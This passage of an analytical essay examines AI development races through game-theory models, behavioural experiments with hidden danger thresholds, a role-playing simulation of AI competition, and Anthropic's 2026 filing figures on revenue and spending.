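At D = 0, racing is better in both columns, so both sides race and get 36 each instead of the 40 they would get if both waited. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma until D reaches 60. Between 60 and 500, each side does best by doing the opposite of the other, which game theorists call chicken. Each side wants the other to wait, and both may race. At D = 100, if neither can tell what the other will do, each side races 77% of the time in equilibrium, which makes the overall chance of disaster 27%. Above 500, neither side races, even if it expects the other to.

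In the trust dilemma, waiting earns a side 10 points more than racing if its rival waits, but 80 points less if its rival races. A side should therefore wait only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will wait too. Neither side has a reason to race if it trusts its rival to wait, but even a small doubt can start the race. Restraint could last once both sides expect it, though that doesn't make it likely.

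### Which game are the builders playing?

People often use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why people don't simply stop. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 called hopes for a safety treaty fanciful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind such views before attacking it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people in every cognitive field. The case for racing to build it assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while competitors do not can dominate everyone else, that a nation's security therefore depends on who gets it first, and that somebody else is already racing or soon will be. In the paper's version of the resulting game,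 a side gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only the other side races. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, just as at D = 0.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disputed the comparison in a 2023 article for Time. She argued that one side can win an arms race, whereas the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. She compared the builders to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far bank. They can all get across if they walk carefully, but anyone who sprints may drown the whole crowd. Sprinting because a neighbour might sprint makes little sense if a second sprinter makes the ice more likely to break. Her analogy resembles the row with D = 600, where waiting is the better reply even to a rival who races.

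That conclusion holds only if defeat is bearable, so people who fear an enemy's victory will reject it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from that fear, granting that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, a race raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI, and damage to liberal democracy. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody race, though it may still race if it expects others to. They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, and that states would be wise to cooperate in controlling its development.

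Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise begin by granting most of what advocates of racing believe. They list five kinds of catastrophe that a race would make more likely: a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI by people seeking domination, a war to prevent a rival from getting AGI, a collapse after repeated disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. The five depend on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first developer could dominate the others. They concede that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but no opponent is certain to, and a state can influence the opponent's choice through deterrence and offers of cooperation.

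However, an advocate of racing doesn't need to be certain that the rival will race. In the trust dilemma in the table, a chance of about 11% is enough. The argument is stronger where it concerns influence, because racing may destroy the trust a state would need to stop safely.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, derive a condition that separates the two games. Exactly one of two countries will build AGI. The first to do so gets A, the other gets B, and each chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

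(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and a coordination game when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating past a cautious rival. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, it is 20. If c is larger, both countries prefer mutual caution and neither gains by leaving it. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, because it would then pay c in any case.

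That last step assumes that the second country to accelerate adds no danger, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list among the limits of their model. If the joint risk in the last row of the payoff table is 40% instead of 20%, racing against a racer yields −270 and waiting yields −240, so the trust dilemma disappears and each side waits. How much danger a second racer adds can therefore matter as much as how bad the disaster would be. Researchers could study the added danger directly, for instance by asking whether one company's precautions protect people when a less careful company is close behind.

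### The case for a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when halting work on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call for such a halt in 2025. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race. Pausing is safe, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be greater than 1. The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the two states and on how uncertain the technology is.

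Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then make the outcome depend on C as follows:

- Below about 1.6, both states race, in what they call the world of preemption.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, which is the trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

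Doubling their measure of uncertainty lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is worth less when it may not win. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the lower limit rises to 2.9. If one state's lead would give it an 88% chance of winning when both pause, the leader pauses and the laggard races for values of C from roughly 1.4 to 3.6. This is because the leader doesn't need to take the risk of racing, while the laggard has little chance of winning otherwise.

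A state that regards human extinction as far worse than any defeat would easily pass these limits. But the model understates what states would give up by pausing. In the model, pausing means developing superintelligence slowly and without risk, so when both states pause, one of them still wins and collects the full benefit. A real moratorium might last for decades and delay every gain from the technology, which would give both states a reason to cheat that the model leaves out.

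Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reaches the opposite conclusion. This preliminary working paper, written with AI assistance, lists five conditions that together make a failure to coordinate very hard to escape, and finds that AI development meets them all. One condition is that each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, which is the point in dispute. Dasdan's main evidence is that drone production in the war between Russia and Ukraine grew from dozens to thousands a month despite talks about limiting such weapons. But drones mainly endanger the enemy, while the case for a trust dilemma depends on a technology that may also destroy its owner.

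### When every stage pays

In most of these models the money arrives only at the end, but in the argument each improvement in AI makes money. Abraham and colleagues partly account for this in a second version of their game, where the countries choose a pace in each round. If AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, which happens with probability p, the countries collect an interim return on what they have built so far.

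These returns can help or hinder cooperation, depending on which pace earns more. With the earlier values, the cost of danger c had to exceed 20 for caution to be the best reply to caution. Now suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and a country earns 10 per round if both are cautious and 15 if it alone accelerates. If each country picks one pace and keeps it, c has to exceed 65, because the extra 5 per round adds up over the long wait for AGI. Steady gains from better AI can therefore cause a race even when the final prize alone would not.

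Countries can respond to each other, though, which makes caution easier to sustain. Suppose both promise caution and switch permanently to the accelerated pace if either breaks the promise. If they earn 12 each per round when both accelerate, caution holds once c exceeds about 23. If they earn only 8 each, it holds even when c is zero, because a country would lose more from the punishment than it would gain by cheating. The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues also cite a study by Han and colleagues (2021) on using rewards and sanctions between competitors to promote cooperation in a race.

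The model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is closer to the ladder, and it includes the hidden threshold. Each of two firms advances its technology at the same steady speed until it stops for good. Each earns a continuous profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward risks a disaster that ends all profits. The risk vanishes once both firms have stopped, just as it would if the disaster lay at some unknown level of technology.

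A firm in this model should keep improving its AI as long as the growth rate of its profit exceeds the risk of disaster per unit of time. Competition raises that growth rate, because a firm that pulls ahead also takes business from its rival. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology by itself makes profit grow at a rate of 0.3, while the risk starts at 0.2 per unit of time and rises steadily. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop after about one unit of time, with a total risk of 22%. If a firm can win customers by being ahead, the growth rate of profit rises to 0.8 when the two are level. The more advanced firm then stops between 1.9 and 3.5 units, with a total risk of 44 to 78%. These values are illustrative, so only the direction of the effect carries over to real firms.

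The firms do stop, because each can see what the other does. At the upper limit, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and stop too, since what the rival could still gain no longer justifies the risk. But if news of a stop arrives after a long delay, the firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

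The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, faster news of whether a rival has stopped does not always help, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

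### Pausing, resuming and hidden models

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. AI poses no danger while its capability stays at or below the level that safety research can handle, and the danger grows as capability moves further above that level. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate β. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research.

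The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the risk two racers would face if they started level with safety research. Below (1 − g) × (α − β), lasting restraint cannot be an equilibrium in which firms respond only to present conditions. From there up to (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above that, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing forever is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At nine tenths of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research helps because firms that wait for it give up less growth.

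Below the lower limit, the reward motive alone is enough to keep the firms racing, because both earn more from a joint race than from joint restraint. A race that goes on forever with any lasting risk is certain to end in disaster. The firms accept this because disaster will probably come late and they discount distant profits. They also count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider losses would find restraint easier.

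Between the limits, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but slowing down alone may not help. In one example, a firm slightly ahead of its rival earns 0.3448 per unit of its starting profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then resumes racing. The firm does better by racing if its rival will not slow down, even though it knows the danger and would prefer a joint slowdown.

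Companies also use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. A longer lag makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that speeds up in secret can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can maintain restraint up to some maximum lag, provided the risk never climbs too high. An outside evaluator who reports on unreleased models would in effect shorten the lag.

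This is compatible with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, that teams are safer when they know less. Teams in that model learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once, whereas firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models learn whether a rival is still advancing and can change course in response. An inspector could therefore help by confirming that a company has paused, while a detailed public ranking of how close the competitors are might encourage the runner-up to cut corners.

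Root (2026) analyses another series of games for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Like the other results, this one is about what players would do if they recognised the risks.

### Builders who doubt the danger

Players' choices depend on how much danger they believe there is. Roussel and colleagues accept this and argue that concern is rising, citing opinion polls, statements by researchers, and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are weak evidence of how much a government would give up to avoid a catastrophe. A moratorium also requires every builder able to reach the threshold to be worried enough, or some way to restrain those who are not, so a rise in average concern is not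 sufficient.

A side that doubts the risk can have reason to race even when neither side should, as in the original D = 600 case. Suppose one side believes the risk is a tenth as large, at 1% if it builds alone and 4% if both build. If the other side waits, it expects 93 from racing and 40 from waiting. If the other side races, it expects about 34 from racing and 14 from waiting. It therefore believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it believes there is no risk, it expects 60 from a joint race and 40 from joint restraint, so it sees no dilemma.

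The worried side can be neither greedy nor mistaken and still not prevent the outcome. With the original payoffs it waits, because −42 is better than −204, and the doubter builds alone, with a true risk of 10% to both. If the worried side also dreads the doubter's victory, as in the last row of the table, it joins the race, because −160 is better than −240. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the dangers alike, and acknowledge this as a limit of their model. This is a serious gap, because opinions about AI risk differ by far more than a factor of ten.

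Even a side that fully believes in the danger will race in the trust dilemma if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival is a doubter. With five independent rivals, any one of which could start the race, it would have to be about 98% sure that each believes in the danger to hold back. To avoid a race, the builders must therefore be persuaded that the danger is real, and each must also know that the others are persuaded. Evidence that everyone saw could do both, but a run of safe generations would seem to prove the doubters right, as it did in Bostrom's story.

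## Experiments and simulation games with a hidden danger point

The stopping calculation shows how much risk a builder should accept when the odds are known. To measure how far people go when the odds are hidden, psychologists have a standard task called the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Lejuez, Richards and colleagues tested it on 86 people in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking* (2002). Each participant inflates a balloon on a computer screen. In the original version, according to UBC Sauder's *Balloon Analog Risk Task (BART)*, every pump earns 5 cents. Participants can collect the money at any time and move on to the next balloon, but if the balloon bursts first, they lose what they earned on it.

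The usual balloon is equally likely to burst at any pump from the first to the 128th, though participants don't know this. *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment* gives the probability that pump number i bursts a balloon that has survived so far as 1 / (129 − i). The risk is under 1% at the first pump, about 1.5% at the 64th, and 100% at the 128th. Each pump adds 5 cents, but the sum at risk also grows, so after 64 pumps another 5 cents is no longer worth the risk.

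People usually stop pumping too early. According to *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults*, a study that used 30 balloons per person, younger adults typically make about half of the 64 pumps that would earn them the most. Always stopping at 32 pumps instead of 64 lowers average earnings only from 1.60 to 1.20 dollars per balloon, and it lowers the share of balloons that burst from half to a quarter. Researchers also often count only the balloons that people cashed in, which leaves out many of the balloons they pumped most and makes participants look more cautious than they were.

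Lejuez and colleagues were studying addiction, health and safety risks, and did not compare their participants with AI developers. The comparison is loose because the temptation on the ladder grows along with the danger, whereas each further 5 cents from a balloon matters less. A participant who bursts a balloon also gets another one and can learn from the mistake.

For AI, differences in how much risk people will take may matter more than the average. Lejuez and colleagues found that players who took more risks scored higher on impulsivity and sensation seeking, and reported more risky behaviour in their own lives. Suppose five people share one balloon and any of them may pump it. Four would stop at 20, 25, 30 and 35 pumps, and the fifth at 90. Their average limit is 40 pumps, which carries a 31% risk of a burst, but the actual risk is 70% because the fifth player can keep pumping after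 the others would have stopped.

### Balloons with a competitor

In *Friend or foe*, Hayne, Grant and colleagues (2023) had pairs of strangers play the task alone, together and against each other, and analysed data from 84 people. When two competitors both cashed in, the one with more tokens kept them and the other got nothing. If an opponent has already cashed in 80 tokens, a cautious player who stops at 64 earns nothing, and has to go past 80 to win. In the cooperative version, both partners had to agree on each action. If they disagreed for ten seconds, the game cashed in their tokens automatically, so the more cautious partner could always end the round.

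Hayne and colleagues nevertheless expected people to pump less in competition than alone. Their study mainly tested whether sensors could distinguish the three situations from brain activity, so this expectation is weak evidence of how rivals behave. In *Explore with Me*, adolescents took fewer risks when they believed someone their own age was watching. An observer isn't a rival, but the result suggests that other people's presence doesn't always make players bolder.

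### When everyone shares the loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which all the players lose together, whereas a burst balloon hurts only the person who pumped it. Six students each received 40 euros and decided in each of ten rounds whether to put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 euros, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the group.

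When the risk was 90%, half of the groups reached the target. At 50% only one group in ten did, and at 10% none did. The payoffs largely explain this. A player who gives a fair share of 20 euros and sees the group succeed keeps 20 euros for certain. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps 4 euros on average when the risk is 90%, 20 euros when it is 50%, and 36 euros when it is 10%. The groups at the two lower risks therefore had little or no financial reason to succeed. The failure of half the groups at 90% is more worrying, because every player knew exactly how much the group needed and success was worth five times as much as failure.

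### Why an uncertain threshold weakens restraint

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people behave when they don't know how much their group must contribute to avoid a loss. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Each student started with 11 euros and could buy up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and up to ten expensive ones at 1 euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost 15 euros. Each student also received a separate payment of 20 euros so that nobody lost money overall.

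Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and that a computerised spinning wheel would pick it afterwards. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the loss was exactly 15 euros or an unknown amount between 10 and 20.

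Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not make groups worse at avoiding disaster. When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided disaster, and in each of the other two, one member had contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four reduced its probability to between 80% and 93%, but all four still met disaster when the wheel was spun.

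These groups had made more ambitious proposals and pledges than the groups that knew the threshold. On average they proposed about 167 chips and pledged nearly 160, but then bought fewer than 80. Most members gave less than they had promised. The students had understood the odds, and their dislike of risk had no measurable effect on how much they gave.

The players' incentives explain much of this. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine members have bought 135 chips between them. The tenth member can buy the last 15 chips for 6 euros, and if they don't, everyone loses 15 euros, so buying is worthwhile. If the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays each member, but an expensive chip costs 1 euro. The same chip is worth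 2 euros to the group. An uncertain threshold therefore turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), the same researchers, Barrett and Dannenberg, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They compared five ranges for the danger point, all centred on 150 chips, with 100 students in each condition. In theory, cooperation should break down when the range is about 16 chips wide, because an extra chip is then worth exactly what it costs. The third column below gives the value of an extra chip, calculated from the payoffs. Each chip costs 1 euro.

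| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Members who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | €15.05 for the 150th chip | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | €1.55 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | €0.80 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | €0.55 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | €0.20 | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid disaster each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the third row, all ten groups failed. The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 and probably come from the same groups, so they don't count as a replication.

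Barrett and Dannenberg apply their findings to the climate, fisheries, drug-resistant diseases and debris in orbit. They don't mention AI, but their reasoning also applies to it if withholding a model is treated as equivalent to buying a chip. A company that withholds its next model gives up all the income from it. If the fatal level of capability could be anywhere in a wide range, withholding one model reduces the danger only slightly, and the company shares that benefit with everyone else. In the experiment, ten people's contributions were added together, so a generous player could make up for a mean one. The AI case is harder because the most advanced system determines how close the world is to the threshold, so nine companies that stop cannot compensate for a tenth that continues.

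### Repeated decisions and late warnings

The students in Magdeburg made only one decision that counted, whereas AI developers can watch each other and adjust. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people from the University of Western Australia play the ten-round game created by Milinski and colleagues. Each had 40 Australian dollars at stake and stood to lose 90% of whatever remained in a disaster. Groups of six had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster when the threshold was known to be 120 dollars, but a 42% chance when it could be anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars.

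These groups did almost as well as a perfectly united group would have done. The range was so wide that full safety would have cost the players all their money. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the best policy for the group as a whole was to contribute about 107 dollars, which gives a 44% chance of safety. The groups contributed 101 dollars on average, far more than the 11 dollars predicted for purely selfish players. Most of the remaining danger was therefore a risk worth taking under the rules of the game, not a failure to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg's students did fail to cooperate, since each would have ended up about 10 euros better off if they had bought all 200 chips instead of only the cheap ones.

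Hidden thresholds can therefore lead to disaster in two ways. They give each player a reason to leave restraint to others, and they can make complete safety require such a large sacrifice that even a united group prefers to gamble. An agreement between AI companies would help with the first problem, but not with the second unless someone also found a way to be safe with less sacrifice or a better way to locate the danger.

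Hurlstone and colleagues tested the value of better information by unexpectedly giving some groups a narrower range for the danger point halfway through the game. When the new range was 84 to 156 dollars, the chance of avoiding disaster was 38%, no better than without a warning. When it was 108 to 132 dollars, contributions rose to 124 dollars and the chance of avoiding disaster rose to 61%. The rise in contributions was statistically significant, but the rise in the chance of avoiding disaster was not, which is unsurprising with only ten groups in each condition.

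Even with the precise warning, only two groups in ten contributed the 132 dollars that would have made them safe. That would have cost each player 2 dollars more than a fair share of the expected threshold. Most groups instead aimed for the middle of the range, which left a 50% risk. If tests revealed roughly how near AI was to a dangerous level, developers might likewise stop at the best estimate and leave little margin for error. Vague warnings can still help, though. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups facing none.

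### Simulated AI races

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent specialist questioned the game's three lead facilitators about the patterns they had seen.

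In the games, the technology companies generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. Races also tended to split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system.

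Players sometimes agreed to slow down, usually because governments stepped in, for example by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even then they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Theft of trained models or the secrets behind them was among the most frequent events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

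The facilitators came to believe that a successful agreement must guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. Such a guarantee would reduce the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, because losing the race would no longer mean subjugation. It might therefore make restraint easier even if nobody learned more about where the danger lay.

These observations can't establish how likely a real race is. The designers set up conditions resembling a race, and one purpose of the game is to make people aware of catastrophic risks, so we would expect players to compete. The evidence also comes from the recollections of people who run the game and believe in its value. The players' behavior once the race was under way is more informative. For instance, they were free to keep their agreements but often didn't. But no comparison group played without rivals or with smaller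 rewards, so we can't tell how much the rewards drove the players and how much the rivalry did.

None of these studies combines all the features of the ladder. The balloon task has a hidden danger point, but the gain from each pump doesn't grow. In the group games, people face a shared disaster, but they pay to avoid it and never earn more by moving towards it. Intelligence Rising includes competition and growing power but has no controlled comparison. A closer test would have people play developers whose profits rise with each step towards a hidden point of disaster, and would randomly assign rivals to only some of them.

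### Can students predict what companies will do?

One objection is that a student who risks 15 euros is very different from a chief executive who risks billions of dollars or everyone's life. Companies also have boards, lawyers and regulators, and they can sign contracts, whereas the students could only exchange numbers on a screen. Barrett and Dannenberg list 20 related studies, and all but one used students as subjects.

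Some evidence suggests that behaviour in the laboratory is related to behaviour outside it. In Lejuez and colleagues' study, the people who pumped the balloons most also reported more dangerous habits. However, this was a correlation among 86 people who described their own habits, and the study did not examine how boards make decisions. A variant of Milinski's game is slightly closer to how an organisation works. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment with 630 undergraduates in which some groups chose representatives to play for them. They favoured people who pressed the other side to contribute. A group that delegates a decision may therefore give it to a tougher bargainer than its average member.

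Role-play has a different weakness. Players in Intelligence Rising lose nothing if the simulated world is destroyed, and they act as they imagine a president or a chief executive would. Their play can reveal a way for an agreement to fail that nobody had considered, but it can't show how often real agreements would fail that way.

Multiplying every sum in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment by a billion would leave the incentives unchanged, but raising the loss without raising the price of a chip could change the result. If each student had stood to lose 150 euros instead of 15, one more chip in the widest range would have been worth 1.55 euros to its buyer, more than it cost. Full cooperation would then have been an equilibrium even with a very uncertain threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the average loss at 15 euros throughout, so they didn't test this. Since extinction is far worse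 than losing a few years' profit, their results may exaggerate how much an uncertain threshold would weaken restraint among developers who fear extinction.

That reassurance doesn't apply to developers who doubt the danger, because the students all knew that a threshold existed, what range it lay in, and what they would lose by crossing it. If a player facing a loss of 150 euros thought the threshold had only a 10% chance of being real, one more chip would again be worth just 20 cents.

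## Investment, revenue and the builders' stated motives

In an experiment, the experimenter decides what each step towards the danger pays. Finding out what each step pays AI companies, and whether the money leads to the next model, requires looking at their accounts. The ladder argument implies that when a developer releases a better model, customers spend more, or investors come to expect that they will. The developer then reinvests its revenue or raises new money, buys more computing power, and trains a better model still. This chain could break at any point. Customers might find last year's model good enough, investors might lose patience, or extra computing power might stop producing much extra capability.

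Until late 2026, outsiders learned about leading AI developers' finances mainly from leaks and announcements. On 26 October, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gave them their first detailed view of a leading developer's finances. A company must file this form with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added its third-quarter results on 2 November and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

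### Revenue and capital spending

Some of the industry's figures are more reliable than others. An independent auditor has to check the annual accounts in an S-1, but not accounts for part of a year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has postponed its own listing until 2027, so its figures come from its executives or from unnamed people who talk to reporters. They are also annualised, which roughly means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, that is much more than its actual sales over the past year.

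*Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) and *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) report Anthropic's results. *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures, while *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a Financial Times count of capital spending, which is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips.

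| Figure | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 2023 | $41 million | Audited accounts |
| | 2024 | $386 million | Audited accounts |
| | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Audited accounts |
| | January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Company accounts for part of a year |
| | July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company accounts for part of a year |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | 2024 | $6 billion | Company statement |
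| | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company statement |
| | September 2026 | Near $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2025 | $410 billion | Press count of company figures |
| | 2026 | $725 billion | Press count of company plans |

The four technology companies also use their data centres for advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, so only part of their spending supports frontier models.

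Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025, faster than the fivefold increase on each rung of the ladder. But a rung stands for a generation of AI, and Anthropic releases several models a year, so the growth per model is much smaller. Growth has also slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts revenue at 4.7 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026 and 11.6 billion in the second. Revenue thus rose by 6.9 billion dollars in the second quarter, but by only about 5.4 billion in the third. This differs from the ladder, where each step pays more than the one before, though a single quarter can't establish a trend.

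Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure also nearly quadrupled in a year, from 2.33 billion dollars in the first half of 2025 to 8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026). These figures cover running models for customers as well as training new ones, so they don't measure the growth in training spending alone.

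### Who paid for each generation

For every dollar Anthropic earned from customers, it spent about $14 in 2023, $9 in 2024 and $2.80 in 2025, when its costs included a $1.5 billion legal settlement. In the first half of 2026 it spent $1.04. These figures count total running costs as revenue plus operating loss. For most of the company's history, then, the gains from one generation of models did not pay for the next, and investors made up the difference because they expected later generations to earn much more.

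By 2026, customers were covering nearly all of Anthropic's costs. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company's revenue per dollar it spent on computing power rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter, $974 million, but had an operating loss of $567 million in the next. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to computing power that Anthropic bought at short notice.

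The filing also reports a net loss of 80.7 billion dollars for the first half of 2026, which is a poor measure of how the business is performing. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) explains that 72.4 billion dollars of the loss is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. When investors valued the company more highly, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

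The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic has used very little of its investors' money, having raised 141 billion dollars and still holding about 131 billion. It will need that money for purchases it has already agreed to. The Tech Portal reports commitments of 895.4 billion dollars, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with 69.8 billion due within a year. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that this total leaves out 150 to 175 billion dollars that Anthropic may have to pay under contracts with no fixed price.

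At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about 68 billion dollars a year. The payments due in the next twelve months would take all of that, and its full commitments are about thirteen times that amount. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) notes that companies have to book computing power years before they know how much their customers will use. The final bill could be lower because some of the agreements are conditional, but Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth 630 billion dollars, and found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value. Its present customers pay for the models it already has, and it is relying on future customers, who may not appear, to pay for the computing power that later models will need.

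### What the correlation proves

Revenue, spending and capability have risen together, but that alone doesn't prove that revenue leads companies to build the next model. Spending came first, and investors' money may have produced the revenue by paying for sales staff and more capacity to serve customers. General enthusiasm about AI could also have attracted both investors and customers.

A better test is whether customers pay more when the model improves. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and concludes that new models are the key to growth. This supports the first step of the argument, but less strongly than it seems to, because customers tend to switch to a new version when one arrives, and the figure doesn't show how much they would have spent if the old version had remained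 the best.

Anthropic's growth may depend heavily on what rivals offer. Mowshowitz thinks it slowed in the third quarter because customers disliked several new Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began to release Astra only in September, so it can explain at most part of the slowdown, and Mowshowitz also mentions a claim that demand is seasonally weak in those months. If he is right about the models, Anthropic earns money by outperforming its competitors as well as by improving on its own earlier models. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models go further for the same reason. Unlike a monopolist, a company with a close rival could not stop improving its model for a while just because customers were content with last year's.

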